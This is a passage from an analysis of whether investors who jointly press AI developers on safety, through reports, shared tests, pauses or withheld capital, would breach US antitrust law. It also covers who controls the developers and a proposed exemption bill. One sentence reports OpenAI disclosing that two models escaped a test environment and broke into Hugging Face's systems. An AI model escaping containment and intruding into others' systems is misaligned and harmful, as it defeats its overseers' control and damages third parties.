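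There are still strong reasons for the rule. Nearly any cartel can claim a public purpose, and the engineers who worried about collapsing bridges also stood to earn higher fees. Judges are poorly placed to decide how much coal a country should burn. Hanawalt and Fitch themselves acknowledge the worry that a few firms could steer US energy policy, whether or not their goals are selfish. A private agreement to cut production also distributes the gains from higher prices badly. A carbon tax would raise the price of coal and give the proceeds to the public, but if investors agreed on a cut, the extra money would go to the coal companies and their shareholders, including the funds that organised it.

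Telling people to ask Congress for an exemption is therefore a better answer than it may sound, and it has worked before. In 1994, the year after the appeals court's decision, Congress passed an exemption for universities that agreed on need-based aid. It let the exemption expire in 2022.

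## Who owns the AI developers and what investors have asked of them

The coal states argue that the Big Three could press coal companies because their large stakes carried votes. At many leading AI developers, outside investors hold a much smaller share of the votes than of the stock. Founders control Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders plan to keep control when it lists its shares. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are more like the coal companies, because no founder there has enough votes to outweigh the Big Three combined.

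### The Big Three's votes at five listed companies

Before its annual meeting, a US listed company publishes a proxy statement that names every investor it knows to own more than 5% of a class of its voting shares. Most of the percentages below come from Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and the equivalent document from Nvidia (2026). The Microsoft percentages are rounded and come from its earlier proxy statements.

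| Company | Founders' votes | Vanguard's votes | BlackRock's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 60.8% (Mark Zuckerberg) | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Alphabet | 52.7% (Larry Page and Sergey Brin) | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Amazon | 8.8% (Jeff Bezos) | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Nvidia | 3.6% (Jensen Huang) | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Microsoft | No large founder stake | About 9% | About 7% |

State Street's stakes in Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia are below the 5% threshold. Its Meta shares were worth $50.6 billion in early 2026, about half as much as BlackRock's, according to the data firm HoldingsIntel.

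Most of the fund managers' figures are from the end of 2023, and Vanguard's division into two subsidiaries has made newer ones harder to find. By April 2026, Vanguard's parent company had reported that it no longer counted as an owner of any Meta shares, but the subsidiaries had not yet reported theirs. Meta's list of large shareholders therefore mentions Vanguard, probably the largest outside investor, only in a footnote. The Nvidia figure covers only one subsidiary, Vanguard Capital Management. That subsidiary owned 6.8% of Amazon in May, level with BlackRock, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?* (2026). The other subsidiary's roughly 127 million Amazon shares would add about 1.2 percentage points.

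The funds have a smaller share of the votes at Alphabet than of the company itself. About 45% of Alphabet's shares carry no votes, while the founders' shares carry ten each, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings. Vanguard's funds held 950 million shares at the end of 2025, nearly 8% of the company, but Vanguard had less than half that percentage of the votes. Its clients would still gain if Alphabet and Microsoft competed less, but Vanguard has little power at Alphabet to make that happen.

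### What founder control does to the profit weight

Zuckerberg has 61% of Meta's votes but only about 13% of its shares, according to PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. The formula for the profit weight shows how much this matters. Suppose a founder owns 13% of company A and nothing of its rival, B. Three index funds each own 7% of both companies, and all the other shareholders are too small to affect the result. If every share in A has one vote, the weight that A's managers give to B's profit is:

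(3 × 0.07 × 0.07) ÷ (3 × 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.13 × 0.13) = 0.0147 ÷ 0.0316 ≈ 0.47

Now suppose the founder's shares carry extra votes, so that the founder has 60% of the votes and each fund has 3%. The funds still receive 7% of the profit:

(3 × 0.03 × 0.07) ÷ (3 × 0.03 × 0.07 + 0.60 × 0.13) = 0.0063 ÷ 0.0843 ≈ 0.07

In the earlier two-company market, the price was $40 without shared owners. It would be about $48 if both companies had a weight of 0.47, and about $41 if both had a weight of 0.07. Even 0.07 may be too high, because a founder with 60% of the votes wins every ordinary ballot and can ignore the funds.

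Founder control at one company benefits buyers much less if its rival has no controlling founder. Suppose B resembles Amazon, with a founder who owns 9% and has one vote per share. B's managers would then give A's profit a weight of about 0.64. In the model, B limits its output, A expands in response, and the price is still about $48. But A sells 37 units and earns about $1,430, while B sells 14 and earns about $550. It is hard to imagine Amazon's executives giving up that much business to Meta for the sake of their index fund shareholders, which is a good reason not to take the model's predictions for AI too literally.

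The example also assumes that the founder has no interest in a competitor, which may not be true of Bezos. The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, pointed out in a proposal for an independent chair at Amazon that Bezos had become co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, an AI company that could compete with Amazon. A founder's stake in a rival raises the profit weight, and the founder's extra votes increase the effect.

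### Control of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, stock market investors could buy into these three developers only indirectly, mainly through their listed backers. That changed when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with his AI company xAI and then raised $75 billion in a share listing in June (Ruwitch 2026, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*). Ruwitch called it the first of three huge listings expected from AI companies that year. As these developers join stock indexes, common ownership will extend to companies that used to have mostly private backers.

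Anthropic's plans would give those funds little say. Its filing of October 26, 2026 creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The seven co-founders would together have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, while a separate trust would elect most of the directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

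The trust gives Anthropic a second centre of power, but perhaps a weaker one than it seems. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them, and that the trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. Mowshowitz also sees the trust as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. Outside investors cannot vote out the founders or the trustees, so they would have to persuade them.

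Control of OpenAI is also separate from most of its shares. When the company reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove directors of the business and received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. New investors have since diluted these stakes.

The profit weight is least useful for companies like these. The formula assumes that the people in control want the highest return on their shares, but a foundation or trust may have to put a public mission first. Its directors could decide to slow down a product for reasons unrelated to a competitor's profit.

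### Developers that own parts of their rivals

Companies can also own shares in competitors directly. Amazon and Google invested early in Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to court documents made public in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat. Google has also owned part of SpaceX since 2015, and gained a stake in a competing AI developer when SpaceX merged with xAI.

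The links have multiplied since then. In November 2025, Microsoft, which already owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia, which has also backed OpenAI and xAI, agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic that same month. In February 2026, Amazon, which had first partnered with Anthropic, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor.

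Some fund managers have also bought into several private developers. Fidelity, which owns 6.1% of Meta's Class A shares, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. BlackRock funds took part in funding rounds at Anthropic and xAI. Because these funds chose their investments, they could have more difficulty claiming the investment exemption than an index fund would.

A direct stake affects competition more simply than common ownership does. Suppose Google takes customers from Anthropic, reducing Anthropic's profit by $100 million. With a 14% stake, Google loses $14 million, so its managers have a reason to give Anthropic's profit a weight of 0.14. Page and Brin's control doesn't reduce this weight, because the founders share in Alphabet's loss. The weight is twice what the three funds produced in the example with a controlling founder. Anthropic has no such reason to consider Google's profit, since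 it owns no part of Google.

But the investments helped pay for Anthropic's growth. Without them, Google might have faced a weaker competitor or none at all.

*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 report by FTC staff, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in the two developers. In return, they received rights to shares of revenue or profit, a say in some decisions and, in some cases, exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

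The staff were concerned that developers would find it hard to switch cloud companies, and that other developers might struggle to get computing power and skilled engineers. They also noted that the cloud companies could see sensitive technical and business information about developers they competed with. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Their concerns resemble those in the du Pont case, because a cloud company, like du Pont, sells to the business it partly owns.

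The FTC brought no case against any of the three partnerships in 2025, though it has been investigating Microsoft's cloud and AI business more broadly. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so its merger rules did not apply to the partnership. The same month, in its case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments and asked instead for advance notice of new ones.

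### AI proposals at annual meetings

Investors have raised AI mostly through proposals at individual companies, and none of those in the table came close to passing. The Alphabet results are from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, and the Meta results are from *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post by a writer called Mr. CorpGov. Both sources also estimate what the results would have been without the founders' high-vote shares.

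| Company, 2026 meeting | Subject of the proposal | Support | Estimated support without high-vote founder shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Board oversight of AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | Oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
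| Meta | Data protection and AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

The estimates assume that the founders voted all their shares with the board, which is likely but not certain. Even if they did, founder control did not decide the outcome of any of these AI proposals, because most other shareholders also voted against them. Support does not seem to be growing, since the proposal on training data received 12.3% at Alphabet in 2025 and almost the same a year later.

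In December 2025, Microsoft's shareholders considered two proposals about AI data and one about the use of its AI tools in oil and gas production, according to Boardroom Alpha, a corporate governance data firm. Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* (2026) page lists the next vote for December 8, 2026. Amazon's 2026 ballot had no proposal on AI safety; the closest was about how the company would meet its climate commitments while building data centres for AI. The Nvidia proposals that Boardroom Alpha lists for 2026 were about voting rules, religious groups, employees' civil liberties and emissions.

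Ballots don't show every proposal that shareholders submit, because companies can leave some out. In the spring of 2026, some investors urged others to vote against an Amazon director because the company had omitted certain shareholder proposals, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026). SEC staff had stopped ruling on most such omissions for that season, which made it easier for companies to exclude proposals.

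The proposal closest to safety concerned board oversight at Alphabet, and asked for AI to be added to the written duties of the board's audit committee. SHARE, a Canadian investor group, filed it for a church pension plan and urged other shareholders to support it in a *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026). Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, partly because it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the new committee as a sign that the proposal had worked before anyone voted on it. That is possible, but Alphabet's many legal and regulatory problems gave it other reasons to create the committee.

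The Big Three evidently gave that proposal little support. It received 461 million votes, fewer than the 494 million Class A shares in Vanguard's last combined report. Vanguard therefore can't have cast all its votes for it, and probably cast few or none. The totals for the proposals on training data and misinformation are high enough to include votes from one or more of the three managers, so they don't show how the three voted. BlackRock's recent record on environmental and social proposals makes its support unlikely.

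The most popular of Alphabet's AI proposals came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, so interest in how AI companies use data extends well beyond the investors who joined climate initiatives. Similar proposals reached the ballots at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which shows that several competitors can receive the same request without any agreement among their largest shareholders.

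### Joint campaigns on AI

The nearest equivalent to CA100+ is an investor coalition on ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that ranks companies on social and environmental issues, launched it in 2022. Its members ask technology companies to publish principles for using AI ethically and to explain how they apply them. They have focused on companies that had not published any. Most leading developers already had, so the coalition has less to ask of them than CA100+ had to ask of coal companies.

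These proposals and campaigns asked for reports, published principles or clearer duties for a board, usually from one company at a time. None asked developers to adopt common safety standards or to slow down, and none appears to have drawn an antitrust complaint. Disclosure requests can carry antitrust risk, as the coal suit shows, but a report on training data reveals much less about a competitor's future output than a forecast of coal production does.

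Calls for a slower pace have come from inside the industry instead, but developers are reluctant to act alone. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic commits in its filing to accepting outside evaluators within the company, but considers other measures to slow AI development worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them. Investors who wanted a slower pace would therefore have to persuade several competing developers at once, and the founders of most of them could refuse.

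## Whether joint pressure for AI safety standards would be collusion

No court has yet ruled on investors jointly pressing AI developers to be more careful. The nearest precedent is the coal ruling, but it is an early-stage decision by one trial judge, and applying it to AI requires inference. The law is firmer on private safety standards and on agreements to produce less, and an investor campaign could resemble either. Investors would run little risk by asking developers to publish safety information, but a lot by agreeing to stop them from training or releasing models, however good the reason.

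### Private safety standards

The leading case concerns conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Almost all of it was steel until 1980, when a manufacturer began offering a plastic version and asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve it. The association is a private body, but many state and local governments copy its electrical code into law. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic at its annual meeting. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told them when to vote, and the proposal to approve plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390.

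The fear that burning plastic conduit would release toxic fumes had a scientific basis, and the jury found that Allied Tube had acted partly out of a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It still held the company liable for $3.8 million in lost profits, before the damages were tripled. The trial judge set the verdict aside, treating the campaign as lobbying, which antitrust law protects. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Allied Tube* (1988). It wrote that agreement on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products".

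Most private standards are nevertheless lawful. The Court said they can greatly benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Most lower courts therefore judge them under the rule of reason.

A second case from 1988 is even more favourable to standard-setters. In *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute*, a maker of sucker rods (parts for oil pumps) complained that the institute had held up its certificate for no good reason. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled that even an unjustified refusal to certify a product does not by itself violate Section 1. Customers could still buy the company's rods without the certificate.

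In his order in the coal case, Judge Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas gave two reasons why that precedent did not protect the climate initiatives. NZAM and CA100+ asked their members for commitments, whereas the petroleum institute left everyone free to ignore its advice. The initiatives' goals also threatened the whole coal industry, not just particular products that fell short of a quality standard.

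The second reason is better because the commitments bound investors, while the relevant freedom in *Consolidated Metal* was that of manufacturers and their customers. A coal company that refused to set a climate target could still mine and sell coal, though some investors might vote against its directors.

Kernodle's reasons would apply differently to two kinds of AI campaign. Investors who promised each other to vote for outside safety tests would be making commitments, but they would not threaten the whole industry, because a developer whose models passed could sell as much as it liked. Investors who demanded that every developer stop would be making commitments and threatening the whole industry.

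### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

Cooperation on safety can also make products less safe. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers and their trade association over a joint programme on pollution controls. The companies had shared research and patents since the 1950s and, according to the government, had also agreed that none would fit new devices before the others. Such an agreement would have prevented any company from winning customers with a cleaner car or showing regulators that cleaner cars were possible. The case ended later that year in a consent decree, in which the carmakers admitted nothing but promised not to restrain each other's work on pollution controls.

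The defendants settled, so no court decided whether they had delayed anything. The accusation still matters for AI because investors could cause a similar delay without meaning to. Suppose they ask five developers to introduce a costly safeguard on the same day in December. A developer that could have introduced it in March has less reason to hurry, and its customers may go nine months with weaker protection. A minimum standard that each developer may adopt early and exceed avoids most of this problem.

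A plaintiff would also have to connect the delay to a financial loss. Drugmand reports that Michigan could not do so in its suit over delayed clean energy.

### Advertisers' brand-safety standards

A more recent comparison comes from advertising. Through the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), an initiative of the World Federation of Advertisers, advertisers and their agencies adopted common "brand safety" rules, which keep a company's advertisements away from content that might embarrass it. In 2024, X sued the federation and several advertisers, alleging that at least 18 GARM members had stopped advertising on the platform after Elon Musk bought it, then called Twitter, in October 2022. The federation closed GARM within days of the lawsuit.

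Judge Jane Boyle, of another federal court in Texas, dismissed the suit on March 26, 2026. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* quotes her two reasons, that X had not alleged that the boycott was meant to help a rival platform take over the market, and that the advertisers had not tried to stop anyone else from buying space on X. Simpson Thacher (2026), the law firm that defended Tyson Foods, quotes her as saying that X's only alleged harm was that "its customers collectively chose X's competitors over X". X had therefore not shown an antitrust injury, a loss that comes from reduced competition, which every private plaintiff must show.

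Rumble, a video platform, lost a similar suit, but partly because it had sued in the wrong place. The court left it free to sue again, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

X has appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which apparently has not yet ruled. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* describes a brief that supports neither side but criticises Boyle's reasoning. The institute says she confused whether the boycott harmed competition with whether X's losses were of the kind antitrust law covers. Assuming the boycott was illegal, lost advertising revenue is the loss one would expect. Yun (2026) goes further in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, arguing that businesses that jointly pressure a trading partner harm that partner directly, even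 if none of the partner's competitors takes part.

The outcome matters to investors because the Fifth Circuit would also hear most appeals in the coal case. If the court accepts either argument, an AI developer that lost money because of joint pressure would probably find it easier to sue.

Federal enforcers have had more success than X. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission and eight states, six of which are also plaintiffs in the coal suit, accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding on a common "Brand Safety Floor". The agencies compete for clients partly on the quality of their brand-safety tools, and the commission said the floor had ended that competition. According to the complaint, as described in PPC Land's *FTC sues WPP, Publicis and Dentsu over brand safety collusion*, each agency would otherwise have developed its own standards and competed on their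 quality, cost and precision.

Dentsu, Publicis and WPP all settled at once. Omnicom and IPG had already accepted a similar order, and Havas later became the last of the six largest agencies to accept one, the Federal Trade Commission reported. The orders forbid agreements that set common brand-safety standards. The court approved them, but nobody had contested the theory behind them, and WPP neither admitted nor denied the accusation, according to MediaPost's *FTC: Dentsu, Publicis, WPP To Discontinue 'Brand Safety' Standards*.

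The theory fits developers better than investors, because the agencies sold the service whose standards they had agreed on, while fund managers do not sell AI models. It could still be used against an investor campaign, because a developer that tests its models more carefully than its rivals can advertise this, and that advantage shrinks if investors make every developer pass the same test. Calling the test a minimum may not satisfy the commission, since the agencies' standard was also a minimum.

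### A pause agreed among developers or their shareholders

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers whether competitors could legally accept such an offer. The agreement would take the form of competitors promising each other not to develop or sell products, which courts normally condemn under the per se rule.

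Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, under nothing more than public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If they all sign a contract to stop, a court might apply the per se rule.

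In an intermediate version, each developer has a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, but one developer's failed test would still keep another developer's product off the market.

A pause would need firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties to work, but these would also prove that the developers had an agreement. An attempt without them failed in 2023, when tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking every developer to stop large training runs for six months and no developer stopped. Felstead also doubts that courts would accept safety as a defence after *Professional Engineers*, though they might be more lenient towards a carefully monitored pause because AI could do catastrophic harm to people who never bought it. Even a developer that expected to win might be put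 off by years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal enforcers decide not to.

If the shareholders make the agreement instead, the per se rule is less likely to apply. Kernodle refused to apply it to investors who pressed an industry in which they sold nothing. On that reasoning, if investors demanded a pause, a court would fully examine its effects. But holding shares also exposes the investors to Section 7.

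A developer that gives in to its own shareholders, without any understanding with its rivals, has probably not violated Section 1, but the shareholders who organised the pressure may have. Felstead's safest version, in which each developer responds separately to outside pressure, is therefore not necessarily safe for the people applying that pressure.

Investors could also end up carrying messages between developers. A fund manager might ask Google whether it would pause if Anthropic did, ask Anthropic the reverse, and pass on the answers. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the fund manager as the hub. The developers would have reached an agreement through it, much as the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* did through the cinema chain. A court would then have reason to apply the per se rule after all.

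### Reports, letters and published safety frameworks

The next table sets out five ways in which investors might press AI developers. The levels of risk are inferences from the cases above.

| What investors do | Agreement among investors | Use of shares | Main effect on AI products | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fund votes for a safety report | None | A vote | Almost none | Very low |
| Several funds sign a letter asking for published safety frameworks | To make a request | Little or none | Better information, unless it reveals product plans | Low |
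| Funds vote together against directors unless developers adopt one outside test | To vote the same way | Votes | Some cost and delay, possibly better quality | Moderate |
| Funds demand that nobody train or release models beyond a threshold | To limit products | Votes or meetings | Less output and innovation | High |
| Funds threaten to sell or refuse new capital | To withhold money | Disputed | Depends on the demand, and capital may cost more | High if the demand limits output |

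A fund that votes alone for a safety report cannot violate Section 1. Section 7 could in theory apply because the fund is using its shares, but a report on past tests gives no developer a reason to sell less or charge more. In their coal statement, the federal agencies treated public reporting as an ordinary subject for investors. Any claim against the fund would be weak, though a state attorney general could still demand documents.

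Several funds might vote the same way for separate reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). After an incident like that, any shareholder could decide on its own that a developer should report more about its safety tests.

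Funds that sign a joint letter have clearly agreed on something, but perhaps only on making a request. Suppose they ask every frontier developer to publish a safety framework, a document that explains which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If each fund remains free to vote as it likes, a plaintiff has little restraint to challenge. But if all the funds later vote against directors at the developers that refused, a plaintiff would present the letter as the start of a common plan, as the coal states did with the climate pledges.

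The antitrust risk also depends on what the framework contains. Competitors can learn how cautious a developer is from its promise to test for biological weapons risks before every release. If the developer adds that its next model will use five times as much computing power and arrive in June, they also learn how soon they need a better product. Such plans are closer to the output forecasts in the coal case, and investors have no safety reason to ask for a release date. If frameworks left these plans out, the letter would be easy to defend under the rule of reason, because customers can use published frameworks to compare developers. A buyer would also struggle to show that the letter had cost it any money.

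### Voting together for one outside test

Suppose the funds instead agree to vote against directors at any developer that refuses to let outside experts test its models under a single standard. Their agreement is explicit, and they are using their shares to enforce it. The case would depend mainly on whether the standard harms competition.

A testing standard would cause some delay. If testing takes six weeks and cannot overlap with other work, customers get every new model six weeks later. A developer that releases four models a year could still release four, so customers would lose less than they would under a cap on output. The investors could answer that customers get a better product, since few hospitals or schools can test an AI model themselves.

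That defence works better for some dangers than for others. A test of whether a model leaks its users' private data benefits the model's customers, but a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon mostly benefits everyone else. *Professional Engineers* and *Alston* suggest that a court would give benefits to people other than customers little or no weight. Tests for the gravest dangers might therefore be the hardest to defend, unless investors could show that customers also want them, perhaps for fear of being blamed for what a model does.

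States, federal enforcers, and customers who had paid more because of the standard could all sue over it. The most dangerous private plaintiff would be a developer that had lost sales by failing the test.

### Standards that shut out smaller or open-weight developers

Even a fair test can cost a small company too much. A $5 million test would use 0.05% of annual revenue at a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 25% at a start-up with sales of $20 million. A large developer might welcome the expense for that reason, and so might a shareholder that owns part of every large developer but none of the start-up.

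Open-weight developers publish a model's weights, the trained numbers inside it, so that anyone can download, run and change the model. A standard that requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would exclude all open-weight developers, because they can't recall copies already on other people's computers. A standard based on what a model can do would let a harmless open-weight model pass.

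A court would not condemn a standard simply because open-weight models failed it more often. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so the standard could reflect a real difference in safety, just as plastic conduit might really have given off toxic fumes. Under *Allied Tube*, the important questions would be who wrote the standard and on what evidence. Independent experts who published their reasons would have a strong defense. A committee from the largest closed developers, chosen by funds that own shares in those developers, would have a weaker one, because it would resemble the 230 new members the steel industry recruited to vote against plastic conduit.

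If a developer that fails to meet the safety standard can still sell its model, *Consolidated Metal* should help the investors a good deal. It would help them less if they also pressed Amazon, Microsoft and Google to keep untested models off their cloud services, because many customers reach AI models through those services.

### A limit on training or release

The closest parallel to the coal case would be investors demanding that no developer train a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or release one above a set level of ability. The coal states must persuade a jury that a demand for lower emissions was really a demand for less coal. An AI plaintiff would have an easier argument on this point, because the demand would explicitly restrict training or release.

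Investors would have a better defence if the limit on releasing models depended on a safety test, because safe models could still reach the market. But if no powerful model could pass, the test would amount to a ban, and a court would probably treat it as one.

Business customers could claim damages, and the many who buy directly from developers would avoid the problem that households face in the coal case. Suppose competition normally halves the price of a given level of ability each year, and a business is spending at a rate of $1 million a year. If a six-month freeze kept the price from falling, the business would pay $500,000 over those months instead of about $423,000. Its overcharge would be about $77,000, or $232,000 after tripling. Proving how fast the price would have fallen would be hard, and valuing a better model that the freeze kept developers from building would be harder.

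Investors who want a slower pace could ask the government for it instead. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They ask the US government to back an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. Nolan notes that they do not ask any company to slow down now. Campaigners might well ask investors to support something similar.

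Signing such a letter would carry very little antitrust risk. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Allied Tube* that people who ask the government to restrict trade are immune from antitrust liability for the restrictions it imposes. But the Court also said companies that cut output together could not escape liability by calling it a way to get a law passed. Investors could sign the letter and lobby for what it asks, but would lose that protection if they also agreed to vote against directors until every developer paused.

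The people who draft such a letter also have to be careful about what they discuss. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". Competitors may discuss what to ask of the government, but if they tell each other when they would pause their own work, the petition would probably not protect that part of the conversation.

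### Selling shares or refusing capital

Investors other than index funds can threaten to sell their shares, and developers that need money for data centres have reason to take the threat seriously. A joint refusal to fund developers would differ from the other four cases because investors compete with each other to provide capital. They would be agreeing about a market in which they do business themselves, so Kernodle's reason for avoiding the per se rule would no longer apply. Courts do not automatically condemn every joint refusal to deal, but the investors could not be sure that a court would apply the rule of reason.

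The developer would be the obvious plaintiff. Suppose it could have raised $9 billion by selling 90 million shares at $100 each, but with fewer buyers the price falls to $90. It must then sell 100 million shares to raise the same amount, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller share of the company. Musk's company X sued advertisers that stopped buying from it, and Musk also controls a frontier developer.

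For now, Boyle's ruling would give investors a good defense, because they too would only be deciding what not to buy. They would have to leave other investors free to invest. They could lose this defense if the Fifth Circuit reverses her.

Investors could also argue that securities regulation rules out an antitrust claim. In 2007 the Supreme Court used that reasoning to block a suit accusing investment banks of colluding over share listings. But the banks' conduct was closely tied to how shares are sold, which the securities regulator supervises. An agreement to slow down AI research has much less to do with that regulator's work.

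Free speech is a weaker defence for investors who seek financial gain. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi. In 1990 it refused to protect lawyers in Washington who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city paid them more, because they were acting for their own financial benefit. Investors who acted only for public safety would look more like the boycotters. But fund managers owe their clients a financial justification and usually say that safety will protect returns, which makes them more like the lawyers.

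### How far the coal theory transfers to AI

The best argument that Kernodle's reasoning transfers to AI safety is that little of it is specific to coal. An investor coalition on AI safety could make the same kind of public commitments and follow them with votes and meetings, probably more openly than the climate initiatives did. Its motive of making AI safer would count as evidence of a conspiracy and would not be a defence.

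The profit motive could also be stronger than in coal. Suppose two developers each spend an extra $10 billion on larger models to take customers from each other, and end up with the same customers as before. Agreeing not to spend that money would save them $20 billion. If a fund manager's clients owned 7% of both companies, their share of the savings would be $1.4 billion. Users would get worse models. These savings would be a more convincing financial reason to restrain competition than any in the coal case, where the states' figures imply that revenue hardly changed.

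The strongest argument against finding collusion is that the investors may have too little influence over AI developers. Kernodle began with the managers' power over the coal companies, and they own about a quarter or more of most of those companies. Founders can outvote everyone else at Meta and Alphabet, and even at Amazon the Big Three probably have less than a fifth of the votes. A plaintiff would have to show that a developer changed its plans because of shareholders whom its founders could safely ignore. The plaintiff would also have to explain why other developers, including foreign ones, did not take the developer's customers.

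The savings would also be less attractive to a universal owner than they look, because much of the $20 billion would have gone to Nvidia and other suppliers in which the same clients own shares. The harm would be harder to see than it is in coal. If people use AI more every year and pay less for a given level of ability, a plaintiff would have to prove that progress would have been even faster without the investors' joint pressure.

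These objections are very strong against a claim over requests for reports or published frameworks, because such requests restrict nothing. They are weaker against a claim over a joint demand to stop training, because the investors have put the restriction in writing. Founders' control might prevent that demand from having any effect, and so from causing damages. But the investors might still lose the investment exemption, because a failed attempt can be enough to lose it.

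## How law and practice could reduce the risk

A new antitrust exemption or official guidance could protect investors who want safer AI. So could a public standard, if investors do no more than ask developers to obey it. Investors can also lower the risk themselves by giving up some forms of joint action. Most proposals in Washington are meant for developers and would benefit shareholders only partly or by accident.

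### The Schiff bill

On July 23, 2026, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would let AI companies cooperate on certain dangers without breaking antitrust law. The bill contains two exemptions. The first would let two or more organisations share information or help each other deal with a "covered" AI security risk. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI to reduce such a risk. This second exemption would legalise the kind of pause between competitors that courts would normally condemn per se.

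The covered risks include theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons; damage to critical infrastructure; and loss of human control. They also include AI that improves itself in a way likely to cause one of these. The list fills a gap in existing law because it covers tests for weapons risks, and such tests are hard to defend as a benefit to customers. It leaves out misinformation and most privacy problems.

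An organisation that relies on the bill must prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, a test that allows only an insubstantial part of its action to serve other ends. Before a joint delay, it must send the Justice Department a written notice that names the risk and the planned restriction. The bill does not require the department's approval or a waiting period, and it does not limit how long a delay can last. The department must keep the notice secret, so customers might never see the reasons for a delay. The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop a delay, but must show that it would probably increase the covered risks overall, for example by letting a Chinese developer catch up.

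The exemptions apply to any "non-Federal entity", a term from a 2015 cybersecurity law that includes companies, non-profits and state governments. A fund manager or a state pension fund would qualify, but Norway's sovereign wealth fund probably would not, because the definition excludes foreign governments. Five pension funds might agree to vote against directors at any developer that releases a model without testing whether it helps people make biological weapons. If they notified the Justice Department first, they could argue that they were coordinating to limit the release of dangerous AI. The exemption would cover Section 7 as well as Section 1, and most claims under state antitrust law, but not consumer protection claims like those BlackRock faces in the coal suit.

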